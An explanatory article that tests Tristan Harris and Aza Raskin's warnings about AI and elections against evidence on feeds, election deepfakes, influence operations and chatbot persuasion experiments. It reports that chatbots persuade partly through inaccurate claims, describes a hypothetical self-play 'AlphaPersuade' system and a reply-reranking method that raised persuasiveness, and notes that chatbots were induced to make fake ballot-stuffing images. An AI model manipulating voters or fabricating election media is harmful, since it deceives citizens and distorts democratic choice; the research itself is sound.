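# Tristan Harris on AI, democracy, elections and the concentration of power

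## What Harris and Aza Raskin said about AI and elections in 2023

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns to change how companies design technology. Since 2023 he has argued that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) endangers democracy. He makes three claims that don't depend on one another: that fabricated media and automated accounts will break people's shared sense of reality, that machines will out-persuade people in politics, and that AI will move wealth and political power to a few companies or states. The campaign's most quoted sentence, a prediction that 2024 "will be the last human election", comes from a talk Harris gave with his co-founder Aza Raskin in March 2023.

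Harris worked at Google in the early 2010s. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls sending 50 colleagues a slide deck about the power that a few dozen designers held over everyone's attention. The deck spread through the company, and Google made him a design ethicist. Most people know him from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about how social media companies compete for attention. In January 2023, he says, employees of the major AI labs called him to warn that competition between the labs was out of control and that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was a dangerous leap. They asked him to use his connections in Washington.

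Harris and Raskin answered with a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, five days before GPT-4 came out. The video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), has drawn more than three million views since they posted it that April. On March 24, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), which they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, put a shorter version of the case to a general audience in The New York Times.

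### First contact, and the evidence from feeds

The talk's central analogy is between social media and generative AI. Harris called social media, where a ranking system predicts which post will keep each person scrolling, society's "first contact" with AI, and generative AI the "second contact." Raskin's mnemonic for the two was curation AI, then creation AI. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Harris said that humanity lost the first encounter, and he listed the damage as information overload, addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, among other things. He added that nobody intended this, since engineers set out to maximize engagement, which seemed innocuous. By the time the harm was plain, journalism, elections and teenagers' social lives all ran through the platforms, which made regulation very hard. Harris calls this entanglement,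 and he wanted society to act on generative AI before it happened again.

Harris treats the first half of the analogy as settled. "Literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," he told the podcaster Sam Harris in an interview that The Singju Post also transcribed. But a harm that arrives alongside social media may have other causes. The writer Micah Sifry argued in 2023, in The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, that the problems existed before the platforms did and that the platforms are not the main thing making them worse. Sifry offered no more data than Harris had, and experiments can provide somewhat better evidence.

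The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one reduced the time people spent there and changed what they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization. Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that showing Facebook users less content from politically like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes.

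Later work on X, formerly Twitter, is more favorable to Harris. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds during the 2024 campaign. Users who saw fewer posts full of partisan hostility felt somewhat warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more felt colder. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Switching people to the ranked feed shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching them off it had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts they had found through it. This may partly explain why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds, which only removed ranking, found so little. Neither switch in the Gauthier study measurably affected how much people disliked the other party.

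So a feed can modestly change opinions and feelings within weeks. That gives some support to the first-contact story, but far less than would be needed to show that primitive AI "unraveled democracy", as Harari and colleagues stated. The experiments cannot rule out this larger claim, because each changed what some individuals saw while the rest of society stayed the same. If ranking systems did their damage by changing how politicians and journalists behave, a trial on individual users would miss most of it.

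Harris puts nearly all the blame on design. Sandra González-Bailón, who led one of the 2020 studies, accepts that users can do little to resist the pull of a network everybody else has joined. But in *The Hardest Part Is Always People* (González-Bailón 2026), she insists that people still decide what to pay attention to, and often decide badly.

### The race dynamic

Harris and Raskin expect second contact to go the same way because of what they call three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. Raskin's example is the right to privacy, which nobody had needed to write into law before mass-produced cameras. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race, and the third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. The summary that accompanied the podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI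 Dilemma* (2023), repeats all three.

Harris describes a race among AI companies that doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Each company reasons that "if I don't race to deploy, I'll lose to the companies that do", he said in *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). He later gave the example of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as the careful one. If it releases weaker models more slowly than its rivals, he says, it loses users, investors and its say in policymaking, and then its caution protects nobody. He summarized the developers' own justification to TIME as "Let the good guys build it."

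By October 2026 Harris was describing a way out of the race. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview about a documentary in which he appears, he said the race changes once the fear of everybody losing outgrows each competitor's fear of losing to a rival. This is correct but incomplete. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the lab comes to regard a shared disaster as worse than defeat, racing is no longer the best reply to a rival who races. But it can still be the best reply to a rival who holds back, if the lab believes it could win safely on its own, which is what "the good guys" believe. Fear might persuade the labs to negotiate, but they would still need an agreement that each could check the others were keeping.

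### From language to computing power

The election prediction comes about 28 minutes into the talk, at the end of a chain of reasoning that Raskin mostly delivers.

Harris and Raskin start by observing that since 2017, when researchers introduced a model design called the transformer, AI developers have been able to treat images, sound, computer code and much else as kinds of language, meaning sequences in which a model learns to predict the missing or next piece. Progress in one area now carries over to the others.

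Raskin then argues that laws are language, and that nation states, religions and friendships depend on it. Harari and his co-authors call language the "operating system" of human culture. Raskin extends the metaphor by comparing a nonhuman that can produce persuasive narratives to a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix.

Election campaigns were already running A/B tests by 2012 and 2016, showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping whichever worked better. Raskin says the difference now is that AI writes the messages, produces synthetic media (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) to accompany them, and tests the results across the entire population. He says it also runs bots that both post and form relationships with individual voters, over as long as six years, solely to move them in some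 direction. He concludes that "whoever has the greater compute power will win", where compute means the processing capacity used for all this writing and testing.

The early steps of the argument are easier to accept than the last one. Institutions do run on language, but propagandists have always had access to the same language, so this shows that persuasion matters but not how much better a machine would be at it. It is believable that AI could write and test messages automatically. The conclusion about computing power, however, also requires that extra computing keep winning extra votes. If the best of a thousand messages works only slightly better than the average one, a campaign with ten times its opponent's computing power gains almost nothing from it. The opponent is testing messages too, and many voters made up their minds years ago. Raskin gave no measurements on any of this. He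 offered "AlphaPersuade", a hypothetical system that would learn persuasion by playing against itself, which is a guess about where a large advantage might come from.

### Who said it, and for which year

In the transcript, Raskin says "2024 will be the last human election." The speaker labels are not perfect, since remarks about using AI to decode animal communication, which is Raskin's project, appear under Harris's name. But the election line falls within a long passage under Raskin's name, and Harris speaks only after it. Raskin also speaks for both men when he explains "what we mean" by the line, and Sifry, who mocked the prediction a few weeks later, credited it to the pair. It seems fair to attribute the idea to both men and the wording to Raskin.

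Harris's own words from that spring are less definite. In the interview with Issues in Science and Technology, published on May 16, he asked whether the 2024 presidential race would be "a human campaign" or information bots "flooding the zone, all run by AI". Raskin's sentence in the talk treats 2024 as still a human election, while Harris wondered whether it would be.

Harris and Raskin were most careful in the Times essay, where they and their co-author wrote that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". The talk gave the same date without the "might". The essay also explains why an election would matter so much to the larger argument. "Democracy is a conversation", the three write, and if someone hacks the language in which people hold it, the conversation breaks down and democracy becomes untenable.

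Harris and Raskin tended to compress their evidence, so their wording needs care. Both the talk and the essay use a survey in which, they say, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. The Connector pointed out that only about 20 percent of the survey's 738 respondents, or roughly 150 people, had answered the extinction question. That is a much smaller base than the essay's "over 700 top academics and researchers" suggests, though it does not show that the other researchers were unworried, which Sifry went on to imply.

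Nancy Gibbs, who directed Harvard's Shorenstein Center, said in the autumn of 2023 that history would remember 2024 as "the first AI election", according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). She and Raskin could both be right, because the same election can be the first in which campaigns use AI widely and the last in which people remain in charge.

### What "human" might mean

Raskin's explanation of the phrase leaves unclear what "in charge" covers. It mixes together at least three different ideas, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

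He may mean that AI does the campaign's work, with "humans as figureheads". A weak version of this is already close to true. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes political players and advocacy groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. But a candidate whose staff draft speeches with a chatbot is still running an ordinary human campaign. The prediction is substantive only if it means that software chooses the targets, the messages and the spending, and people just approve its choices. An observer with access to a campaign's records could check this.

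The claim about computing power is bolder. It would be true if election results followed computing power even after accounting for money, incumbency, the economy and the candidates themselves. Campaigns buy computing power with money, so separating the two would be difficult, and the claim could easily amount to the old complaint that the richer side wins. The Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* reports a serious rival view from Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, who holds that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors" to pursue the goals they already had. If AI strengthens both sides about equally, results will still depend on the same factors as before.

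The claim could also mean that voters' judgment will no longer be their own, which is the most alarming reading and the one that the six-year bot relationships suggest. To establish this, one would have to show, roughly, that voters came to hold views through concealed manipulation, that those views followed what the system's operator wanted regardless of their merits, and that the voters would have rejected the influence had they known about it. Showing only that AI changes minds would not be enough, because leaflets and conversations with neighbors do that too. Researchers can test parts of the claim in an experiment, but it would be extremely hard to establish in a real electorate, especially if the bots were effective.

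These can happen separately in practice. A fully automated campaign might not persuade anyone. Computing power might decide a close race by producing better turnout lists, without impairing any voter's judgment. A campaign run entirely by people could still use a few deceptive companion bots.

The prediction that 2024 would be the last human election counts 2024 itself as a human election, so nothing that happened in that election could refute it. Taken literally, the prediction covers every vote since, including the US midterms of November 2026, but the talk and the essay both point to the 2028 presidential race, which is the first real test. *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (Sanders, 2024) and other reviews of 2024 address a separate fear, that deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation would overwhelm that year's elections. Harris's question in May 2023 relates to that fear, as does Raskin's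 remark, after he had played a voice clone built from three seconds of audio, that 2023 was the year in which "all content-based verification breaks".

Asked in 2023 about AI and misinformation, Harris wondered why earlier models had not filled the internet with automated accounts, and said that perhaps they had and nobody could tell. A quiet 2028 ought to count against the prediction, but a believer could explain it away with the same argument. Because some bots may go undetected, counting the ones people catch will not show whether the prediction was right. A fair test in 2028 would need to examine what the campaigns' own systems did and who was directing them.

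## Fake media and automated accounts in elections since 2024

The prediction about the last human election can't be tested until 2028, but there is already a good deal of evidence on Harris and Raskin's warnings about fake media. Campaigns and foreign governments have had access to cheap generative AI for two US election cycles.

In the March 2023 talk, Raskin played a voice clone that software had built from three seconds of audio. It was a deepfake, which is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Harris observed that banks rely on recognizing voices, and he compared the new software to unlocking every door in society that depends on such a check. In his broader forecast about content-based verification, Raskin seems to have meant that nobody would be able to tell from a voice, a face on a video call or an identity card whether it was genuine. But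 people can usually also check who posted a clip, whether a newspaper has confirmed it and whether the person in it denies it, so the forecast is only really frightening for elections if those checks fail too.

Harris's own scenario concerned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The US government was then negotiating over where TikTok should store Americans' data, which Harris thought missed the danger. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that if he were the Chinese Communist Party and wanted to hurt the United States, he would send every American user a filter that gave them Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's voice, and let millions of angry imitations drown out ordinary argument. The attack would work wherever the data was stored and however the app ranked its videos, and Raskin added that it would be legal. There is no public record of a government trying it. Unlike the deepfakes most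 people worry about, the imitations wouldn't have to fool anyone, because the harm would come from their volume.

Automated accounts could make the same kind of noise in writing. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) raises this concern about legislators, who read their mail partly to learn what voters care about. In 2020 the two political scientists sent about 7,200 state legislators letters on six issues, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. On three issues the legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on the other three the response rate was only about two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters. Harris has also imagined China or Russia releasing deepfakes while cyberattacks shut down pipelines, gas stations and banks.

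### Believing fakes and doubting the truth

A fake can do harm most obviously when people believe it. To change an election this way, it has to reach voters, they have to believe it before anyone corrects it, and enough of them have to vote differently or stay home as a result.

Fakes can also do harm when nobody believes anything. Once voters know that convincing fakes are common, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In Hewitt's radio interview *Technologist Tristan Harris On “The Social Dilemma”* (2023), Harris warned more generally of a world in which "no one knows what's true". Kreps and Kriner point out that believing nothing is a reasonable precaution for an individual voter, and they expect voters who keep paying attention to fall back on party loyalty.

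Some experimental evidence supports the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno gave more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

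Trump tried the tactic in August 2024, when he said that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Many people had filmed the same crowd, so reporters could easily show that the photograph was real. A secret recording with only one witness would be much harder to prove genuine.

### The 2024 elections

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. A street magician in New Orleans had made the recording for a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and state prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of both charges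 in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, so the call did not decide the result, though it may have kept some people at home.

The robocall got so much attention partly because there was little else like it. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

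That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few hundred dollars per fake is little to a campaign that wants one but a lot to someone who wants ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that making fakes was never the main obstacle, since whoever makes ten thousand still has to get people to look at them.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists based in Switzerland, counted more incidents, 215 in all, in a broader review, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). It found that AI was used in about 80 percent of 2024's competitive national elections and judged AI's role harmful in roughly seven out of ten incidents. The two sets of percentages do not really conflict, because Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether someone meant to deceive, which is a narrower question than whether the use was harmful. Neither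 team measured whether anyone's vote changed.

Commentators often cite Romania as a case where AI affected an election. On December 6, 2024, the country's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in the polls, won the first round. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, as well as undisclosed payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu. The court listed AI among its reasons, along with other digital technologies and undeclared funding. But the files mostly describe operators coordinating many accounts and paid promoters to push a candidate up TikTok's rankings. In Harris's terms, this is first contact (the algorithms that rank social media posts) rather than second contact (generative AI). The operators may have used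 generative AI to write comments, but the scheme did not need it, and nobody has established how many votes the scheme changed. The case lends some support to Harris's worry about automated accounts but has little bearing on deepfakes.

### From 2025 to the midterms

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a realistic fake news bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly said that she was still running, Meta took the video down, and she won by a landslide. It would be rash to generalize from this case, because few lies are so easy for their victim to correct.

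The same month, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, speaking a sentence about the government shutdown. Schumer had said the words, but in a print interview. Official party organizations were now willing to publish deepfakes under their own names, and in 2026 they and their allies did so routinely.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of AI-generated ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad by his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Another ad, by the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity, showed a fake Talarico singing. The ad drew millions of views, according to *How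 James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). Texas has criminalized deceptive election deepfakes since 2019, but according to KEYT, the law applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election.

The best count of such ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. By May 2026 it had found 33 AI ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By October 11 it had found 220, with $137 million spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. The total reached $187 million in a tally after the election (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending up to October. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, thinks this is because Republican voters have been more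 relaxed about AI.

An increase this large is almost certainly real. Even if the project had missed nine-tenths of the AI spending in 2024, the figure would still have risen several hundredfold. But the $187 million is what campaigns paid to show ads that contained some AI, and some of those ads used it only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. The sum is also small compared with the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle.

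Most of the notorious examples also don't fit either of the two routes to harm very well. Few viewers can have thought that Talarico really took a crayon to a Bible. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study that draws on people who make this material, found that political consultants and influencers tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. An obvious fake can still work as a vivid caricature. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still absorb its false claim, and The Express Tribune (2026) describes research in which disclaimers did not stop people from being persuaded. This kind of ad may therefore work even without the confusion over what is real that Harris and Raskin worried about.

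Foreign operators still had reason to hide their involvement. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had shut down Russian and Iranian influence operations that relied on ChatGPT. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Iranians invented seven journalists and used these identities to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets. The Russians ran a front research center in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, while the Iranians' AI-written social media comments attracted little notice.

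The Iranian operation is more interesting for Raskin's forecast. Readers who can't judge a story by its content look at its source, and the operators got around this by fooling editors at real outlets. This also gave the stories an existing audience, which mass commenting had failed to do. But the outlets were modest, and the operators had to keep up seven plausible careers.

### The skeptics' case and the reply to it

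Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, because people who wanted false stories could already find more than they could consume. A larger supply would mostly go unread. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that successful misinformation goes to people who already agree with it and don't examine it closely, which is why crude fakes do well. In one Indian case, an editor cut the word "not" from a politician's speech. The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, documented seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made items in the 2024 US election. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and adds that people share such material as social signaling, for which accuracy matters little.

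In Britain in 2024, a video spread in which a Labour politician, Rachael Maskell, told a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. Her lips seemed out of sync with her words, and the BBC logo wobbled. Verdict reports that the footage was genuine but nine years old, and that the people sharing it had passed it off as recent. Even an excellent deepfake detector would not have exposed the false date.

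Nate Persily told the Ash Center's panel before the 2024 elections that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem," because deepfakes were rare and coverage of them could teach people to distrust authentic material. His objection applies to people like Harris, and an experiment supports it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about political deepfakes did not make them better at spotting fakes but did make them more likely to disbelieve real videos. By March 2026, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist poll cited by FiftyPlusOne (2026). Harris could fairly answer that a real danger remains even if people stop mentioning it, but the experiment's finding should worry anyone who tells large audiences that verification has already broken.

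Critics of the skeptics usually reply that the known cases are only those that somebody caught. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their database may have many gaps, and a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) calls its total an undercount, because it relies on disclaimers, news reports and what its coders can spot. Software is not much help yet. When Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves. OpenAI can catch only people who use its products, so it would not detect an operator running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a private machine.

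A single fake that swung a national election would be unlikely to stay hidden. It would have to reach a great many voters, so the victim's campaign would see it too and have every reason to expose it. Hidden fakes are more plausible in private messages, in local races with few reporters, or as many small deceptions whose combined effect nobody measures.

The other reply, that the tools have improved, is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in December 2024 that better technology would not make AI disinformation much more effective. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that election security researchers have since got several chatbots to produce realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. More importantly, the argument from demand applies best to material that people seek out and share. A campaign that spends millions on television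 airtime can reach viewers who do neither. The skeptics were right about 2024, but 2026 was a different kind of election, and researchers have counted its ads but not yet measured their effect on votes.

### Verified humans and a price on posting

Harris proposed two remedies in his May 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology. Platforms would verify that each account belongs to a real person and that nobody has more than one. They would also charge people progressively more for posting more often, as an insurer raises premiums for someone who keeps making claims. Harris reasons that ideas about free speech date from a time when speaking took far more resources than listening. He says software has reversed this, and attention is now a shared resource that anyone can exhaust.

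The main objection to verification is that it threatens privacy and anonymous speech. A platform that checks identity documents holds a list connecting names to opinions, which hackers can steal and governments can demand. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995, and in more repressive countries anonymity keeps people out of prison. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Venezuelan journalists who had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not retaliate against the reporters, whom a real-name system would expose.

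It may be possible to verify that someone is human without recording who they are. Sandy Pentland, an MIT professor on the Ash Center panel, pointed to Taiwan, where he said users are anonymous to one another but verified as real people. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a more private version. An issuer such as a government office checks a person once and gives them a single digital credential. The person uses cryptography to prove to each website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. A site can refuse a second account from the same person, but neither the site nor the issuer can trace the account to a name. Pentland also wants to be able to "track down bad guys", but a system that allows this cannot be completely anonymous.

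Even a perfect credential would show only that a person holds the account. That person could rent the account out or let a chatbot write every post. The rising price would at least slow such an account, but volunteer organizers and local reporters would have to pay it too, and a rich campaign could easily afford it.

Both remedies suit an operation like the one in Romania, which depended on thousands of accounts, although they would not have affected the paid influencers. They would have had almost no effect on the midterm ads. Paxton's campaign was a known human organization with money to spend. Most of the 28 states with laws on AI in political ads require only disclosure, and more than 70 percent of the AI ads that the Wesleyan project had found by October did not disclose the use of AI.

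## How far conversations with AI change political opinions

Harris and Raskin's second warning is about software that can hold a conversation with a particular voter, learn what that voter cares about and keep talking for years. A campaign ad, by contrast, gives everyone the same message and has no way to respond to objections.

Raskin called his version "AlphaPersuade", after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, partly by playing against itself. In his thought experiment, two AI systems each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it, and the one that succeeds more often wins. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the 2023 talk, Raskin said that this was already possible and that the system would become "better than any known human at persuasion".

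Harris said social media companies had competed for attention, and he expected chatbot companies to compete to become each user's closest confidant. He and Raskin call this the race to intimacy. His example was Replika, an app that offers AI friends. Raskin added that AlphaPersuade would end up inside whichever chatbot became a user's closest confidant. This would lead to the six-year bot friendships in his election prediction.

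AlphaPersuade's design has a weakness, which is that the score in Raskin's game depends on how another AI responds. A system might become extremely good at extracting compliments from software without getting any better at changing a person's mind. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a correct score every time. Training a system on people requires measuring their responses, which is slow and expensive.

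### What the experiments found

Researchers have now tested AI persuasion on a great many people. Participants usually rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. The persuasion effect is the average change compared with a control group, which typically chats about something unrelated to politics. A ten-point effect means that the average rating moved ten points, not that one voter in ten changed sides.

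In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 percent of the time, leaving aside ties. Without them, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with them, the result was uncertain on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, which most resemble a presidential race. The researchers asked for opinions only right after the debate, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

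Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The typical setup moved opinions by 9.4 points, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

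Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues, in a study that *Nature* published the same day. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a bot promoting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The larger shift is about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020, although those ads had very little effect. In tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, the bots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

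Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the biggest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. By 2024 most Americans had held a view of Trump for years, but few probably had a settled view on psychedelics law. If that explains why opinions moved more on the ballot measure, then ballot measures, primaries and local races are more exposed to persuasive chatbots than the presidential contests in Raskin's prediction. A referendum like the fictional European one of 2029 that Altman describes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, in which invented AI personas argue for mass deportation across thousands of forums, would also be the kind of vote that is more exposed.

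Raskin's claim that AI would beat any known human at persuasion now looks largely right for text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in almost 19,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The researchers got this result by telling commercial models to supply information, without needing a system like AlphaPersuade.

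When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Facts, tailoring and computing power

Harris and Raskin assume that AI will persuade people by tailoring its messages to them. In the 2023 talk, they warned of "perfectly personalized narratives" aimed at extremists. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris imagined asking ChatGPT to find something in a religion that would persuade a particular group.

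Tailoring messages to the individual has so far mattered much less than this. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on demographic and political data as well. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

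The Salvi experiment points the other way, possibly because its instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which made the choice of argument more important. A model that can make 25 arguments will probably include one the listener cares about, even without information about who they are. But none of these experiments gave a model anything like the information a companion would gather over years of private conversation, so tailoring could still matter.

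Supplying facts, or what look like facts, has a larger effect. In the *Science* experiments, models told to present information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. In the contest with experts, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

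The claims do not have to be true to persuade. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to focus on information. In the contest with experts, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it actually had. A model told to fabricate evidence was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, so lying does not seem to help in itself. Accuracy more likely falls because a model that has to make dozens of claims runs out of good ones.

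Persuading people with a list of reasons is less sinister than the hacking that Harris and Raskin describe. Someone who changes their mind after hearing reasons is doing roughly what a citizen should do, provided the reasons are true. But many aren't, and the listener can't tell which.

Facts also seem to change opinions without making people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the information strategy produced the fewest of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. A campaign might therefore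 gain more by using AI to urge its supporters to vote than to argue with its opponents.

The evidence gives little support to Raskin's line about "greater compute". Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built something close to a working AlphaPersuade, with people supplying the score. They used more than 56,000 human conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change minds, then had chatbots draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one rated most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, although they wrote at least 12 times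 as much text as they sent.

A campaign with little money could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a rich one. A leading AI company that trained a model for persuasion might do considerably better than these researchers did, and such companies have the most computing power. But the advantage would come mainly from the training, and a rival campaign that could rent the model would share it.

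### Bots as friends

Most of these experiments involved conversations of a few minutes between strangers. Researchers have barely begun to test the effect of a six-year friendship like the one in Raskin's prediction.

People seem to bond with chatbots quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, their view of it had moved much closer to their view of their own companions. But the participants already liked the idea of AI companions, and the study was not about politics. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of Replika, also did not cover politics. It looked at users' social health.

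Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, came closer. They had Italian adults discuss climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the data can't show how opinions would have changed without one. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions. This suggests that repeated argument is hard to sustain. But a friendly companion would keep users more easily than these chatbots, which were told to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject.

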